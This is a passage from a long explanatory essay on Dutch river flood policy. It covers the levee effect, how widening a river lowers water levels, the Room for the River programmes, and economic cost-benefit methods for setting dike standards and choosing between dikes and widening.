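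The levee effect describes only the added losses from building behind a dike, but people build there because they gain from it. In the polder where the value at stake grew from €1 billion to €12 billion, expected annual damage rose by €2 million. If being in the polder instead of on higher ground is worth even 0.1% of the extra €11 billion each year, the residents gain €11 million a year. Much of the Dutch population lives on land that could flood, and few would call settling there a mistake.

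Even the WetTown model gives this reply some support. When levees lost about half their height to decay over 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew least, but when they lost only about 5%, it grew most, despite its rare catastrophes. White's 1950s study also accepted that building on a flood plain could be justified if it did not endanger others and the occupants understood the risk.

The stronger the protection, the more the damage at stake must grow to cancel out its benefit. If the dike in the example reduced the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 10,000, the damage at stake would have to grow from €1 billion to more than €100 billion before the expected annual damage exceeded the original €10 million. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* (Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,729 floods since 1950 and found that adaptation had considerably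 reduced their impact, though adaptation includes more than dikes. In American metropolitan areas, *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found that levees were the most effective measure, reducing losses by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder.

These results mostly describe past floods, and a few decades of records contain few floods large enough to overwhelm a strong dike. The Dutch rivers are an extreme case because no major dike on them has failed since 1926. Researchers can count the houses behind those dikes, but they cannot observe how much damage the next breach would do or how much of it would come from deeper water, extra building or poor preparation. The evidence supports the claim that higher dikes make rare floods worse, but not the broader claim that they usually increase total risk.

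The size of the levee effect also depends on the rules for building. Nicholas Pinter, an earth scientist at UC Davis, recommends levees where people and valuable buildings are already concentrated. His counterexample is Natomas, in the Sacramento area, where the levee was built first, to attract development. Ding and colleagues found that American laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the levee effect. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that most American towns have built little or nothing on flood-prone land this century, and that most new building on such land has been in Louisiana and Florida.

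But building rules can also create a false sense of safety. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, studied the official maps of zones where a flood has at least a 1 in 100 chance each year. Developers build just outside these zones, where the rules are looser and the ground may be barely safer. According to ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, up to 24% of all US development lies within 250 metres of such a zone.

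## What does giving a river more room do, and what did the Dutch build?

Raising a dike lets the river stand higher without flooding the land. Widening the river lowers the water instead, so the existing dike has height to spare. Engineers can estimate the drop with Manning's equation, a nineteenth-century formula for water flowing down a channel under its own weight. For a channel much wider than it is deep, the equation is

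Q = (1/n) × B × h^(5/3) × S^(1/2),

where *Q* is the flow, *B* the width, *h* the depth, *S* the slope and *n* the roughness of the bed. Doubling the width doubles the flow that the channel can carry at a given depth. Doubling the depth more than triples it, because deeper water also runs faster. If flow, slope and roughness stay the same, depth varies with width to the power of −0.6.

If a river is ten metres deep at high water, widening it by 10% along its whole length lowers the depth to 10 × 1.1^(−0.6) ≈ 9.44 metres, a drop of about 0.56 metres. By the same formula, the increase in design discharge from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second would raise the original ten-metre depth by 39 centimetres, somewhat more than the roughly 30 centimetres that Delft Hydraulics calculated for the Waal. Widening the river by 6.7% along its whole length would cancel the rise.

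### Why a short widening does less

Nobody can widen a whole river at once, and widening one stretch lowers the water much less. In a slow lowland river, the water level at any point depends on the level just downstream. Below the widened stretch, the river's width and flow are unchanged, so its level stays the same. The water at the lower end of the stretch is therefore as deep as before, but if the stretch is 10% wider, the water moves about 9% slower and loses less height to friction. A surface that used to fall ten centimetres per kilometre now falls about 8.3. Three kilometres upstream, at the top of the stretch, the river is five centimetres lower than before, about a tenth of the drop from widening the whole river.

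The drop in water level extends upstream of the works and fades over tens of kilometres. A town therefore benefits from widening beside it or downstream, but gets almost nothing from widening upstream. This means the people who give up land often live downstream of the people they protect.

Bottlenecks are the best places to widen a river. Where the banks narrow it to half its usual width at the same depth, the water runs twice as fast and its surface slopes four times as steeply, so each kilometre of widening there lowers the water level much more than it would elsewhere.

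Extra land also carries less water than its width suggests. By the same equation, a strip of flood plain under three metres of water carries only 13% as much per metre of width as a channel ten metres deep, even if the ground is equally smooth. Bushes and fences reduce the flow further. Lowering the water level by a few tens of centimetres can therefore take hundreds of metres of land.

### Ways of making room

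Dutch engineers have several ways of giving a river more room, and they often combine them:

- Moving a dike inland makes the flood plain wider.
- Digging out the flood plain makes the water on it deeper, so that it carries more.
- A side channel through the flood plain takes part of the flow from the main channel.
- A bypass, or high-water channel, carries water around a narrow place when the river is very high and may stay dry for years in between.
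- Removing obstacles, such as low embankments on the flood plain, lets the water cross it more easily.
- Giving up a polder means lowering or removing its dike so that high water can flow through.

Dutch Water Sector's *Room for the River Programme* also lists water buffers, which instead hold back part of the peak so that less water has to pass downstream.

All these measures make a flood less likely. Klijn, Asselman and Wagenaar (2018), in *Room for Rivers*, found that widening the Dutch rivers also reduces the damage if a dike does break. At the same flow, a wider river stands lower against the dike, so less water runs through the gap. If the river stood four metres above the polder and widening lowers it by half a metre, about 18% less water flows through each metre of the gap's width. Raising the dike instead increases the damage if it breaks.

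Klijn and colleagues add that a river with a wide flood plain is less sensitive to mistakes about future flows. In the example with ten metres of water, the extra 1,000 cubic metres a second raises the river by 39 centimetres in the original channel and 37 in the wider one. The difference is small, but a flood plain helps more than the simple formula predicts, because its capacity grows quickly as the water on it deepens. They treat this lower sensitivity as a separate advantage from lower risk. It matters in the Netherlands, where the design discharge had changed three times in 25 years.

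### The Room for the River programme

The programme had to raise the safe capacity of the Rhine branches from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second, the new design discharge, according to its *20e voortgangsrapportage*, a progress report written during the works. The lower Meuse had to safely carry 3,800 cubic metres a second. Planners strengthened dikes only where widening the river was impossible or too expensive. Both houses of parliament approved the plan unanimously in 2006, after a quarter-century of quarrels over the river dikes.

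The required discharge made no allowance for climate change, but in answers to the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of parliament, the minister explained that the designers had taken a possible discharge of 18,000 cubic metres per second into account.

Rijkswaterstaat counts 39 measures at 34 locations along the IJssel, Waal, Nederrijn and Lek. The initial budget was about €2 billion, and *Room for the river*, a page by the Dutch engineering consultancy Haskoning, gives a total of €2.3 billion. The difference is not necessarily an overrun, because the government adjusted the budget for wages and prices over the years. When most of the work was under way, the consultants Andersson Elffers Felix (2013) judged the money sufficient but expected some measures to miss the 2015 deadline. The last works finished in 2019.

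The second goal was "spatial quality", which meant making the river landscape more attractive and useful. This was also a way to get local authorities to take part. According to research by the environmental lawyer Frank Groothuijse and others, reported in Utrecht University's *Room for the River*, central government set the flood-safety targets and paid for landscape improvements along with the flood works. Local authorities could therefore add nature areas or recreation that they already wanted. A national project office checked that each project met its target on time and within budget. The researchers credit this arrangement with winning public support early and preventing lawsuits.

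The programme still displaced people. Its planners expected about 150 homes and 40 businesses to make way for the river.

### Moving the dike at Nijmegen

East of Nijmegen the Waal bends sharply and narrows between the old city on the south bank and the village of Lent on the north. The planners wanted to move the Lent dike 350 metres inland, dig a channel through the freed land, and leave an island between the channel and the river. Some residents of Lent would lose their homes.

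The plan also surprised the city government, which had just won approval for the Waalsprong, a large housing development on the north bank. The new dike could interfere with it. Residents drew up an alternative, but the government rejected it because it did not meet the requirements for the flow of the river.

The city then changed its position. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, the municipality realised it could use the project to rebuild the riverfront, and it made a series of agreements with central government. One provided for a new bridge over the Waal, which the city needed for its traffic. Nijmegen also got a river park on the island and a redeveloped Lent.

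Rădulescu and colleagues present Nijmegen as a model for other cities. Two of the three had ties to Rijkswaterstaat, and they write more about the city's gains than about the households that left. The bridge and the park compensated the municipality, but did much less for families whose houses stood in the way of the channel. Still, the residents' plan did not meet a physical requirement, and a design that left the bottleneck too narrow would have kept the water high for everyone upstream.

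### Farming in a polder that floods

The Overdiepse Polder lies on the Bergsche Maas, the lower course of the Meuse. Builders lowered the river dike there so that high water can flow through the polder, according to Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology.

Land that the river may flood is generally unfit for houses, but the farmers wanted to stay. OECD's *The Room for the River programme* credits an interest group with the idea of building houses on mounds (*terpen* in Dutch). This let the farmers keep living and raising cattle on land that the state had given back to the river. The mounds protect people, animals and buildings, but the fields around them still flood. At Munnikenland, another of the programme's sites, the builders made a dike wide enough for cattle to take refuge on.

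People lived with the Beerse Overlaat in much the same way, but these farmers helped design the arrangement. It also combines prevention with resilience, because the polder makes floods less likely upstream and the farmers limit the harm when the polder floods as intended.

The OECD's page belongs to a collection of projects that public bodies submit themselves, so it is favourable. It does mention some friction between people who wanted new solutions and project managers who put progress and money first.

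### Effects on water, nature and house prices

Ralph Schielen of Rijkswaterstaat thinks the programme has largely achieved both its goals. The evidence on the water level is mainly calculation, because no measured flow at Lobith has come near 16,000 cubic metres a second. OECD's page cites the high water of early 2018, which caused no problems, as proof of success. That is weak evidence, since the dikes also held in 1995, before anyone had widened the river. According to Blik op nieuws' *Ruimte voor de rivier om overstromingen te voorkomen*, the water minister, Vincent Karremans, believes that widened stretches of river limited the damage in Limburg in July 2021, though he said this while announcing plans for more of them.

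The evidence on nature is better. Menno Straatsma of Utrecht University and colleagues compared ecological maps from before and after the works and combined them with field records of plants and animals. Biodiversity scores rose in 76% to 93% of the 179 flood plains they examined. Fast-spreading species did best, but many others had not returned even to suitable habitat. Straatsma recommends connecting the habitats along the river better and paying more attention to what endangered species need.

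Silt was a possible problem, because a flood plain that traps a lot of it gradually fills up again. Side channels and lower embankments brought more silt onto the altered flood plains, but the water there also ran faster, which kept more of the silt moving. The river's water level was also lower, so it flooded the unaltered flood plains less often. Modelling by researchers at Utrecht found that these effects nearly cancelled out over the whole system, although some places trapped more silt.

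People also seem to like living near these projects. Tatiana Filatova, who studied house prices with colleagues, told Delta that homes lose value after a flood but usually regain it within about ten years, as people forget. She said projects like those in Room for the River raised prices. If so, river widening can attract people and property just as a dike can. Lent is an obvious place to look for this, because the city was building a new district there while the state was moving the dike.

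### A sinking river bed

While the programme was lowering high water levels, riverbed erosion was worsening problems at low water. Dikes and groynes (stone dams built out from the banks) hold the Dutch rivers in place, so the current cuts into the bed instead of shifting sideways. In some stretches of the Waal, the bed has dropped by 1.5 to 2 metres in recent decades, according to a June 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*.

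As the bed sinks, the river level and nearby groundwater fall too. This dries out farmland and nature reserves and can damage the foundations of buildings. Where engineers have held the bed in place with a hard layer, as near Nijmegen, that layer now sticks up above the surrounding bed and ships have less water over it. The bed also sinks unevenly, so at low water the Waal draws a growing share of the Rhine, and less reaches the IJssel and the IJsselmeer, the large lake that is the country's main freshwater reserve.

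Six of the eight summers since 2018 were dry. The drought of 2018 cost inland shipping and its customers an estimated €295 million, and farming between €560 million and €1.9 billion. These figures show how much depends on the river in a drought, but they are little help in estimating what repairing the sinking riverbed would save, because nobody knows how much of the farm losses it caused.

The flood of July 2021 gouged holes up to 16 metres deep in the Meuse along the Belgian border. New holes could form whenever the water is high, exposing pipes and cables and undermining flood defences.

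The ministry's researchers compared two remedies for the Waal. One was to keep dumping sand and gravel to replace what the river carries away. This could hold the bed in place but would do too little for shipping, nature or the distribution of fresh water. The other combined some dumping with a "multi-channel system", in which extra channels run beside the main one. At high water they take part of the flow, so the main channel runs more slowly and erodes less. Builders would also narrow the main channel slightly to keep it deep enough for ships in a drought. By Manning's equation, narrowing a channel by 10% increases a depth of three metres by about 20 centimetres.

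### Room for the River 2.0

The government launched Room for the River 2.0 in April 2025 to deal with the sinking river bed and future high water. In January 2026 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026) set out decisions for that year on how to stop the bed from sinking and how much room the rivers will need to carry high water safely.

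The cabinet made the first choice in July. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit maatregelen stabilisatie bodem grote rivieren en afvoerverdeling Rijntakken bij laagwater* (2026), it prefers a multi-channel system on the Waal and added sediment. The channels would run from the Pannerdensche Kop, where the Rhine first divides, to Zaltbommel. One aim is to send at least 315 cubic metres a second towards the IJssel and Nederrijn whenever the flow at Lobith is above 1,300. Outside experts who reviewed the research thought this was the right direction, but they were unsure of the exact effects and advised the government to learn as it builds.

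Money will limit the pace. The researchers estimate that construction will cost €2.5 billion, or €4 to €5 billion including a hundred years of upkeep. The government has €802 million available up to 2039, less than a third of the construction cost. That will pay for a first phase on the middle Waal and for sediment on the Rhine branches and the Meuse. The cabinet calls the first phase "no-regret" because these channels would be useful even if later governments never built the rest. It has also set aside about €80 million a year for later measures. At that rate, the remaining €1.7 billion of construction would take about 21 years after 2039, unless somebody else contributes.

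The channels are also meant to help nature, but support for that goal has weakened. In October, Eikelboom (2026) reported in *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur* that the same minister was emptying the fund for restoring nature in rivers and coastal waters, a serious setback for people who were preparing projects.

The second choice, about room for high water, was more contentious because it affects land behind the dikes. Near Ooij, just upstream of Nijmegen, a bend in the Waal keeps too much water out of that branch when the Rhine is extremely high. Gelderland Magazine's *Waal bij Ooij* (2026) explains that the flood plain there has too little room, partly because earlier projects have used it. Widening only the north side would not solve the problem on the inside of the bend. The ministry therefore proposed keeping 100 to 150 hectares available, some of it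 behind the dike, possibly for a high-water channel.

The government research report *Alternatieven en effecten beleidskeuzes Ruimte voor de Rivier 2.0* (2026) concludes that using all the available land behind the dikes will leave no margin. It also concludes that during this century the rivers will become unable to fully serve flood safety, fresh water, nature, shipping and economic development together. River widening therefore has a limit too, and the Dutch could reach it while the design discharge is still rising. How fast it rises depends partly on Germany and Belgium, so the ministry is studying how much water could be held back upstream and expects results in 2027.

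On 4 December 2026 the cabinet named eight new areas it wants to keep free along the Meuse, Waal and IJssel, according to Nieuws.nl's *Bouwverbod langs rivieren* (2026). They are near Hattem, Veessen, Zutphen, Steenderen, Ooij, Beuningen and Haaften and in the municipality of Altena. The cabinet also enlarged an existing area near Wijchen and dropped three others, at Keent, Hedel and Drongelen, because they are no longer needed for the rivers. People can still live and farm in the reserved areas, but within a few years the government will ban new housing estates and large business parks there.

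These reservations, which the government has used since 2006, directly address the levee effect. They keep expensive buildings off land that may later be needed for the river, and they could prevent another conflict like the one at Lent. Regional authorities along the Meuse backed the proposal in September because building now could make later widening impossible or needlessly expensive, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Partners Deltaprogramma Maas steunen voorstel Ruimte voor de Rivier 2.0* (2026).

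The drawback is that municipalities and landowners accept limits now for works that may never happen. The government does not expect to need any of the works before 2050. It will publish the reservations in the draft national water plan on 21 December, when anyone can object. It hopes to fix the exact boundaries and the type of measure for each area by 2029. Until then, people in these areas cannot be sure whether their land is included. In early November the ministry was still studying whether and how it could compensate them.

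## How were dikes and river widening compared on cost?

In 2005 economists at the CPB, the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, estimated that stronger dikes alone could bring the rivers up to the legal safety standard for about €1.4 billion. The government's preferred mix of river widening and dikes would cost about €2.2 billion. The mix would also improve nature and the landscape, so the choice depended partly on how much those improvements were worth. It also depended on how much safety the country should pay for, and the Dutch had had a formula for calculating that since 1956.

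### Van Dantzig's rule

David van Dantzig, the Delta Commission's mathematician, looked for the dike height that minimised the combined cost of building and future floods. If each metre of extra height costs *k* for the whole dike, raising it by *x* metres costs *kx*. Each extra metre divides the flood probability by the same factor, which matches the straight line Wemelsfelder had found on logarithmic paper. An initial probability *P0* therefore falls to P0·exp(−αx), where *α* is the rate at which extra height reduces it. If a flood does damage *V*, the expected annual damage is P0·V·exp(−αx).

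That damage recurs every year, so the planner has to add up all the years to come. Economists count a future euro as less than a present one and shrink it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, the discount rate *δ*. At a rate of 2%, losing €1 million every year for ever counts as €1 million divided by 0.02, or €50 million today. Economists call this the present value. The total cost is then

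K(x) = kx + P0·V·exp(−αx)/δ.

Raising the dike pays as long as another centimetre costs less than the damage it prevents. Total cost is lowest where the two are equal, at k = α·P0·V·exp(−αx)/δ. Solving for *x* gives van Dantzig's rule:

x = (1/α)·ln(α·P0·V/(kδ)).

In an invented polder, the flood probability (*P0*) is 1 in 1,000 and a flood would cause €10 billion of damage (*V*). Raising the dike costs €100 million per metre (*k*), the flood probability falls exponentially with added height at a rate of 3 per metre (*α*), and the discount rate (*δ*) is 2%. Then α·P0·V is €30 million and kδ is €2 million, a ratio of 15. The best raising is ln(15)/α, or 0.90 metres, which costs €90 million and cuts the flood probability to 1 in 15,000. The remaining expected damage has a present value of €33 million, compared with €500 million if the dike is left alone.

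The best flood probability is kδ/(αV), which does not depend on *P0*. A weak dike and a strong one that protect the same land at the same building cost should therefore end up equally safe, though the weak one has to be raised more.

### How long the hazard lasts

If the hazard ended after *T* years, the planner would add up fewer years of damage, and the factor 1/δ would become (1 − exp(−δT))/δ. With *T* = 10 and δ = 2%, this factor is 9.06 instead of 50. In the polder example, the ratio then drops from 15 to 2.7, and the best amount to raise the dike drops to 0.33 metres.

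| How long the hazard lasts | Best raising | Flood probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.33 m | 1 in 2,700 |
| 50 years | 0.75 m | 1 in 9,500 |
| 100 years | 0.85 m | 1 in 13,000 |
| For ever | 0.90 m | 1 in 15,000 |

If the hazard lasted less than about three and a half years, no raising would pay at all.

In this calculation, the permanence of a hazard is by itself a reason to invest more in durable prevention, because a dike built once goes on preventing damage every year. It also strengthens the case for other things that last, such as a side channel or a house on a mound. It doesn't strengthen the case for a service that costs the same amount every year, such as a standing evacuation team, because the costs continue for as long as the benefits.

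The rule also shows the trade-off between spending on prevention and spending on resilience. If people in the polder changed their buildings so that a flood did half as much damage, this would save €250 million in present value with the old dike. With the dike at its best height, it would save only €23 million, most of it because the dike could be 23 centimetres lower. Where dikes are cheap compared with what they protect, a planner who looks at average losses will spend most of the money on dikes.

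### Growth, fixed costs and repeated raising

According to Bos and Zwaneveld, Van Dantzig assumed that the potential damage from a flood would grow by 2% a year and used a discount rate of 4%. Damage growing at this rate has the same present value as constant damage discounted at 2%, so allowing for growth led him to a higher dike. He also assumed that the land would sink by 0.7 metres a century relative to the sea. Despite these expected changes, he concluded that each investment should restore the same fixed flood probability.

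The CPB economist Carel Eijgenraam reworked the method for Room for the River. In *Veiligheid tegen overstromen* ("Safety against flooding"), the first part of the CPB's two-part appraisal, Eijgenraam (2005) projected that annual damage on the upper rivers would grow by just over 3% a year if nobody acted. Economic growth accounted for 2 percentage points and higher river flows for the rest. On the lower rivers, where the rising sea matters more, the figure was about 6%. That is higher than the 4% discount rate, so if such growth continued, the present value of the damage would have no limit, however high the dikes were first raised. A planner in that position has to raise the dikes repeatedly, and decide when to raise them as well as by how much.

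To decide when to raise a dike, Eijgenraam compared the expected damage that raising it would prevent in the first year with a year's interest on the cost. Suppose the work costs €100 million, so a year's interest at 4% is €4 million. If raising the dike now would prevent €3 million of expected damage this year, the water board does better to wait. If that damage grows by 3% a year, it reaches €4 million in about ten years, and it is then time to build.

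The size of each raising depends largely on fixed costs, which are the same for a small job as for a large one, so it is cheaper to raise a dike by a lot occasionally than by a little every few years. Eijgenraam found that the best raisings would last 40 to 65 years. The best first raisings were between 40 and 120 centimetres, though 30 would often have met the legal standard. In the polder example, with *α* at 3 and damage growing at 3%, a similar raising of 49 centimetres keeps expected damage below its old level for 50 years.

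Under such a plan, the flood probability drops each time the water board raises the dike, then rises gradually until the next raising. Each cycle has lower probabilities than the last because there is more to lose behind the dike. Eijgenraam (2008), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, concluded that planners should keep the expected yearly loss within a band and let the flood probability fall as the economy grows. A legal standard that stays at 1 in 1,250 for decades slowly becomes too lax.

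In the polder example, building a dike 30 centimetres too low adds €19 million to total costs, compared with €10 million for building it 30 centimetres too high. Because nobody knows the exact optimum, Eijgenraam advised building somewhat earlier than calculated.

### The best standards for 22 dike rings

Eijgenraam applied the method to 22 dike rings (areas enclosed by a connected line of dikes, dunes or high ground) along the rivers. In 16 of them, the legal standard allowed a higher flood probability than the average under the best plan, and in nine of those the allowed probability was more than twice that average.

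The level of protection worth paying for varied widely between areas. The Kromme Rijn and Gelderse Vallei dike rings contain large towns behind a short stretch of dike, so strong protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents. Their economically best average flood probabilities were 1 in 35,100 and 1 in 53,700, while the law required only 1 in 1,250. The Noordwaard, a polder with a few hundred inhabitants and dikes on every side, had a legal standard of 1 in 2,000 but was worth protecting only to 1 in 150. This result supported the government's plan to open the polder to the river.

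The count of 16 depends on which probability the legal standards are compared with. The law formally set a maximum probability, and the standards did not look much too lax overall when compared with the highest probability that the best plan would ever allow. Eijgenraam preferred to compare them with the average probability because the authorities treated the standard as a target to reach in time. In 2001, 19 of the 22 dike rings failed to meet it.

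He also calculated each ring by itself, although a flood in one polder lowers the water level in the river for the others. A flood in the Betuwe, the large polder between the Waal and the Nederrijn, would make every other ring on the upper rivers safe enough. Accounting for this would probably reduce the total investment needed, but it would also raise the question of who should flood first, a question the Beerse Overlaat once raised.

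Eijgenraam judged that the €2.2 billion the government planned to spend was roughly in line with the flood damage it would prevent, at a return above 4%. Because the calculations for the dike rings used the cost of raising dikes, this supported spending more on flood safety but did not yet support widening the rivers.

### The national study

In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised the government to make every flood standard at least ten times stricter, but it did not analyze the costs and benefits. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) tested that advice with an extended version of Eijgenraam's model and more than 600 simulations of how water would spread after a breach.

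Kind found no support for a general tenfold increase. Many coastal standards were already stricter than the damage justified, but the river standards were too lax. Along the central stretches of the Rhine and Meuse, the best standard lay mostly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. One reason was that many river polders could fill to a depth of four or five metres, while floods from the sea would generally be shallower. Another was that the Boertien Commission had never examined a standard stricter than 1 in 1,250.

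The best standard depended mainly on how the damage compared with the cost of preventing it:

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of cutting flood probability tenfold | Best standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of central Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe and neighbouring polders | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

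Zutphen, a small town on the IJssel, has less than a tenth as much to lose as the Betuwe but deserves better protection because its dike is short. Kind found that, across all the areas, dividing the flood damage by the cost of cutting the probability of flooding tenfold, then multiplying by 38, gives a good estimate of the best standard. A ratio of 100, for example, gives a standard of about 1 in 3,800. Van Dantzig's rule, with Kind's discount rate of 5.5%, gives a multiplier of 42. The later models changed the timing of the work considerably, but the old formula still comes close to the right level of safety.

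The estimates are uncertain, mainly because future damage is hard to predict. For a best standard of 1 in 2,000, Kind gives an 80% range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the areas is more reliable because it held when these uncertainties were tested. According to Bos and Zwaneveld, the government accepted the results as a basis for policy in 2014. Raising standards in only three critical regions saved an estimated €7.8 billion of investment and still cut expected damage and casualties by two-thirds.

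Kind assumed that planners would meet each standard by strengthening dikes, because that is generally the cheapest method. The study left out measures that limit damage after a breach, because the Dutch had little experience with them. It can therefore help planners decide how much to spend on prevention, but not whether widening rivers or limiting damage would have been a better use of the money.

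### Dikes or widening, branch by branch

The CPB first compared the two approaches in 2000, in a quick study of the lower rivers that Bos and Zwaneveld summarise. Assuming a flow of 18,000 cubic metres a second, it estimated that rerouting the Meuse or the Waal would cost about €140 to €150 million a year, sending more water down other branches about €110 million, and raising dikes "more than" €110 million. Each plan would prevent about €1 billion of expected damage a year, so any of them was far better than doing nothing, and their costs differed little.

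Five years later the economists had data on about 700 possible measures. In *Kosteneffectiviteit van maatregelen en pakketten*, the second part of the appraisal, Ebregt, Eijgenraam and Stolwijk (2005) measured safety as the drop in the design water level multiplied by the length of river affected. A drop of 30 centimetres along ten kilometres counts as 3,000 square metres. Strengthening a dike does not lower the water, so for dikes they counted the drop that the strengthening made unnecessary.

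The economists then used statistics to estimate what safety, new nature, a better landscape and better recreation each usually cost. For each measure, they added up the usual costs of its benefits to get a benchmark. A measure that cost more than its benchmark was poor value. The benchmark is demanding because they left the most expensive measures out of the estimate.

Their figures show that dikes were cheaper than measures that lower the water on some rivers and more expensive on others. On the IJssel, dikes cost about €10,100 per square metre of drop, against a benchmark of €12,700 for measures that lower the water. On the Nederrijn and Lek, they cost €7,400 against €9,300. Dikes cost slightly more than the benchmark on the Meuse, at €10,000 against €9,100, and much more on the Waal, at €26,200 against €17,600.

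Complete packages of widening still cost more than dikes on every branch, because they also included nature and landscape. The next table compares the costs of dikes alone with those of the government's preferred mix, in millions of euros and including upkeep. Both packages met the safety standard. The last column gives the extra benefits of the preferred mix at standard prices.

| River | Dikes alone | Preferred mix | Extra cost | Extra benefits |
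|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJssel | 339 | 660 | 321 | 180 |
| Nederrijn and Lek | 190 | 409 | 219 | 71 |
| Waal | 771 | 1,025 | 254 | 341 |
| Meuse | 72 | 121 | 49 | 60 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,372 | 2,214 | 842 | 652 |

By this measure, widening was worth its extra cost on the Waal and the Meuse, but not on the IJssel or on the Nederrijn and Lek. But standard prices are average costs, and people may value the benefits at more or less than that. The price of nature matters most. In these projects a hectare of new nature cost €229,000, while the government was creating nature elsewhere for €40,000 to €50,000. Ebregt and colleagues concluded that combining nature with flood safety does not generally save money. They suspected the 2015 deadline was part of the reason, because it often forced the state to buy land compulsorily.

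By a rough calculation, the preferred mix would have broken even if each hectare of new nature had been worth about €296,000, at least six times the price elsewhere. For the Waal alone, the figure is about €171,000. The calculation treats all the extra benefits as new nature, but some were recreation or additional lowering of the water, so the true break-even value could be higher or lower.

The economists also put together a cheaper package that used only dikes on the IJssel, Nederrijn and Lek, kept the preferred measures on the Meuse, and replaced one expensive project on the Waal. It cost €1,487 million, which was €727 million less than the preferred mix. On the Waal, it cost €66 million more than dikes alone and provided extra benefits that would normally cost €305 million. By the same rough calculation, this widening breaks even at about €50,000 a hectare, close to the ordinary price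 of nature. The case for widening part of the Waal was therefore good even without placing a high value on nature, but the case for the programme as a whole was much weaker.

The expensive project was the dike relocation at Lent, opposite Nijmegen, which the government carried out. Replacing it with the alternative would have saved about €188 million. Ebregt and colleagues thought the alternative deserved serious consideration, but could not tell how long it would be sufficient. The first part of the appraisal supported relocation instead. In it, Eijgenraam named Lent as a place to build well beyond the legal requirement, because correcting a design that proved too small would be very expensive.

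### Benefits and harms outside the comparison

The comparison favoured dikes in one respect. Ebregt and colleagues counted improvements to the landscape but gave dike strengthening a zero for everything except safety, even though protests over lost houses and landscape had delayed the river dikes for decades.

The comparison also counted only the drop in water level, so it left out two other benefits of widening that Klijn and colleagues found: less damage if a dike breaks, and less sensitivity to errors in the expected flow. Van Dantzig's rule suggests that the lower damage is worth little on average once floods are very rare. In the polder example, the remaining expected damage has a present value of €33 million, so cutting the damage from a flood by a fifth would save about €7 million.

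The lower sensitivity also looks small. In the earlier example of a river ten metres deep, it amounted to only two centimetres of water, which lowers the flood probability by about 6% when *α* is 3. These benefits could matter more in floods far beyond the design level, where a wide flood plain carries much more water than the simple formula allows. If only average losses are counted, they seem unlikely to close a gap of €842 million.

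### The Scheldt

*Designing a long-term flood risk management plan for the Scheldt estuary* (Broekx, Smets and colleagues, 2010), a Belgian study, came to a more favourable conclusion about using land. North Sea tides reach far up the Scheldt into Flanders, the northern part of Belgium. The study compared a storm surge barrier near Antwerp with higher dikes and with flood control areas. A flood control area has a low dike beside the river and a high one further back. In a severe storm, water runs over the low dike and stays there until the river falls, which lowers the flood's peak instead of carrying the water onwards.

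The researchers simulated storms of twelve different strengths, for current conditions and for 2100 with the sea 60 centimetres higher. That rise increased the yearly flood risk fivefold. They added up costs and benefits until 2100 at a discount rate of 4%.

| Plan | Cost of building and upkeep | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge barrier | €387 million | €340 million |
| Higher dikes, for a 1-in-4,000 storm | €255 million | €456 million |
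| Flood control areas, for the same storm | €217 million | €491 million |
| Flood control areas with tidal nature, for the same storm | €233 million | €520 million |

Broekx and colleagues warned against concluding that flood plains are always better than dikes. When they tested measures zone by zone, dikes worked best in the zone furthest downstream. In the next zone, higher dikes mostly moved the flood elsewhere, and only storage reduced the damage. The best combination, 1,325 hectares of flood control areas and 24 kilometres of raised dikes, prevented more damage than the barrier at about a third of the cost.

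Much of this gain came from giving up equal protection for everyone. With the best combination, Antwerp would be safe against a storm with a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000, small towns against one of about 1 in 2,500, and the countryside against one of about 1 in 1,000. This would lower total damage, but people in the countryside would bear more of the risk.

### Putting a price on landscape

Ebregt and colleagues declined to put a value on the landscape. They could have asked people how much they would pay for it, but thought this impractical for hundreds of measures and doubted that everyone would accept the answers. Instead, they used standard prices to show what a better landscape cost and left politicians to decide whether it was worth the money.

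Broekx and colleagues estimated the monetary value of some ecological benefits. They used a survey of about 800 people, who would pay €1.68 on average to visit a flood control area, and also counted services such as cleaner water and carbon storage. Letting the tide into the areas raised these benefits from €13 million to €71 million, which more than made up for the additional loss of farmland.

Another survey asked about 1,600 people what they would pay for more wetlands even if they could never visit them. The average was €15.50 per household a year. The researchers left this out, partly because they could not assign it to a particular number of hectares and partly because people might already have been thinking of benefits such as cleaner water. For every million households, €15.50 a year has a present value of about €390 million at a 4% discount rate, as much as the barrier would cost.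 Including it could therefore change whether the benefits of more wetlands exceed their costs.

### Discount rates

Under van Dantzig's rule, the flood probability a planner should accept is proportional to the discount rate. In the polder example, that probability is 1 in 15,000 at 2%, 1 in 7,500 at 4% and about 1 in 5,500 at 5.5%. Eijgenraam and the Scheldt researchers used 4%. Kind used 5.5%, which the Dutch government then prescribed for most projects. At 4%, the rule would make Kind's standards about a third stricter.

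The discount rate also affects the choice between dikes and river widening. Planners can raise a dike today and raise it again in fifty years, but they must spend most of the money for a new channel at the start. A dike raising that will cost €100 million in fifty years has a present value of €14 million at a rate of 4% and €37 million at 2%. A higher rate therefore favours raising dikes in small steps over building large works that last.

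### Lives and ruin

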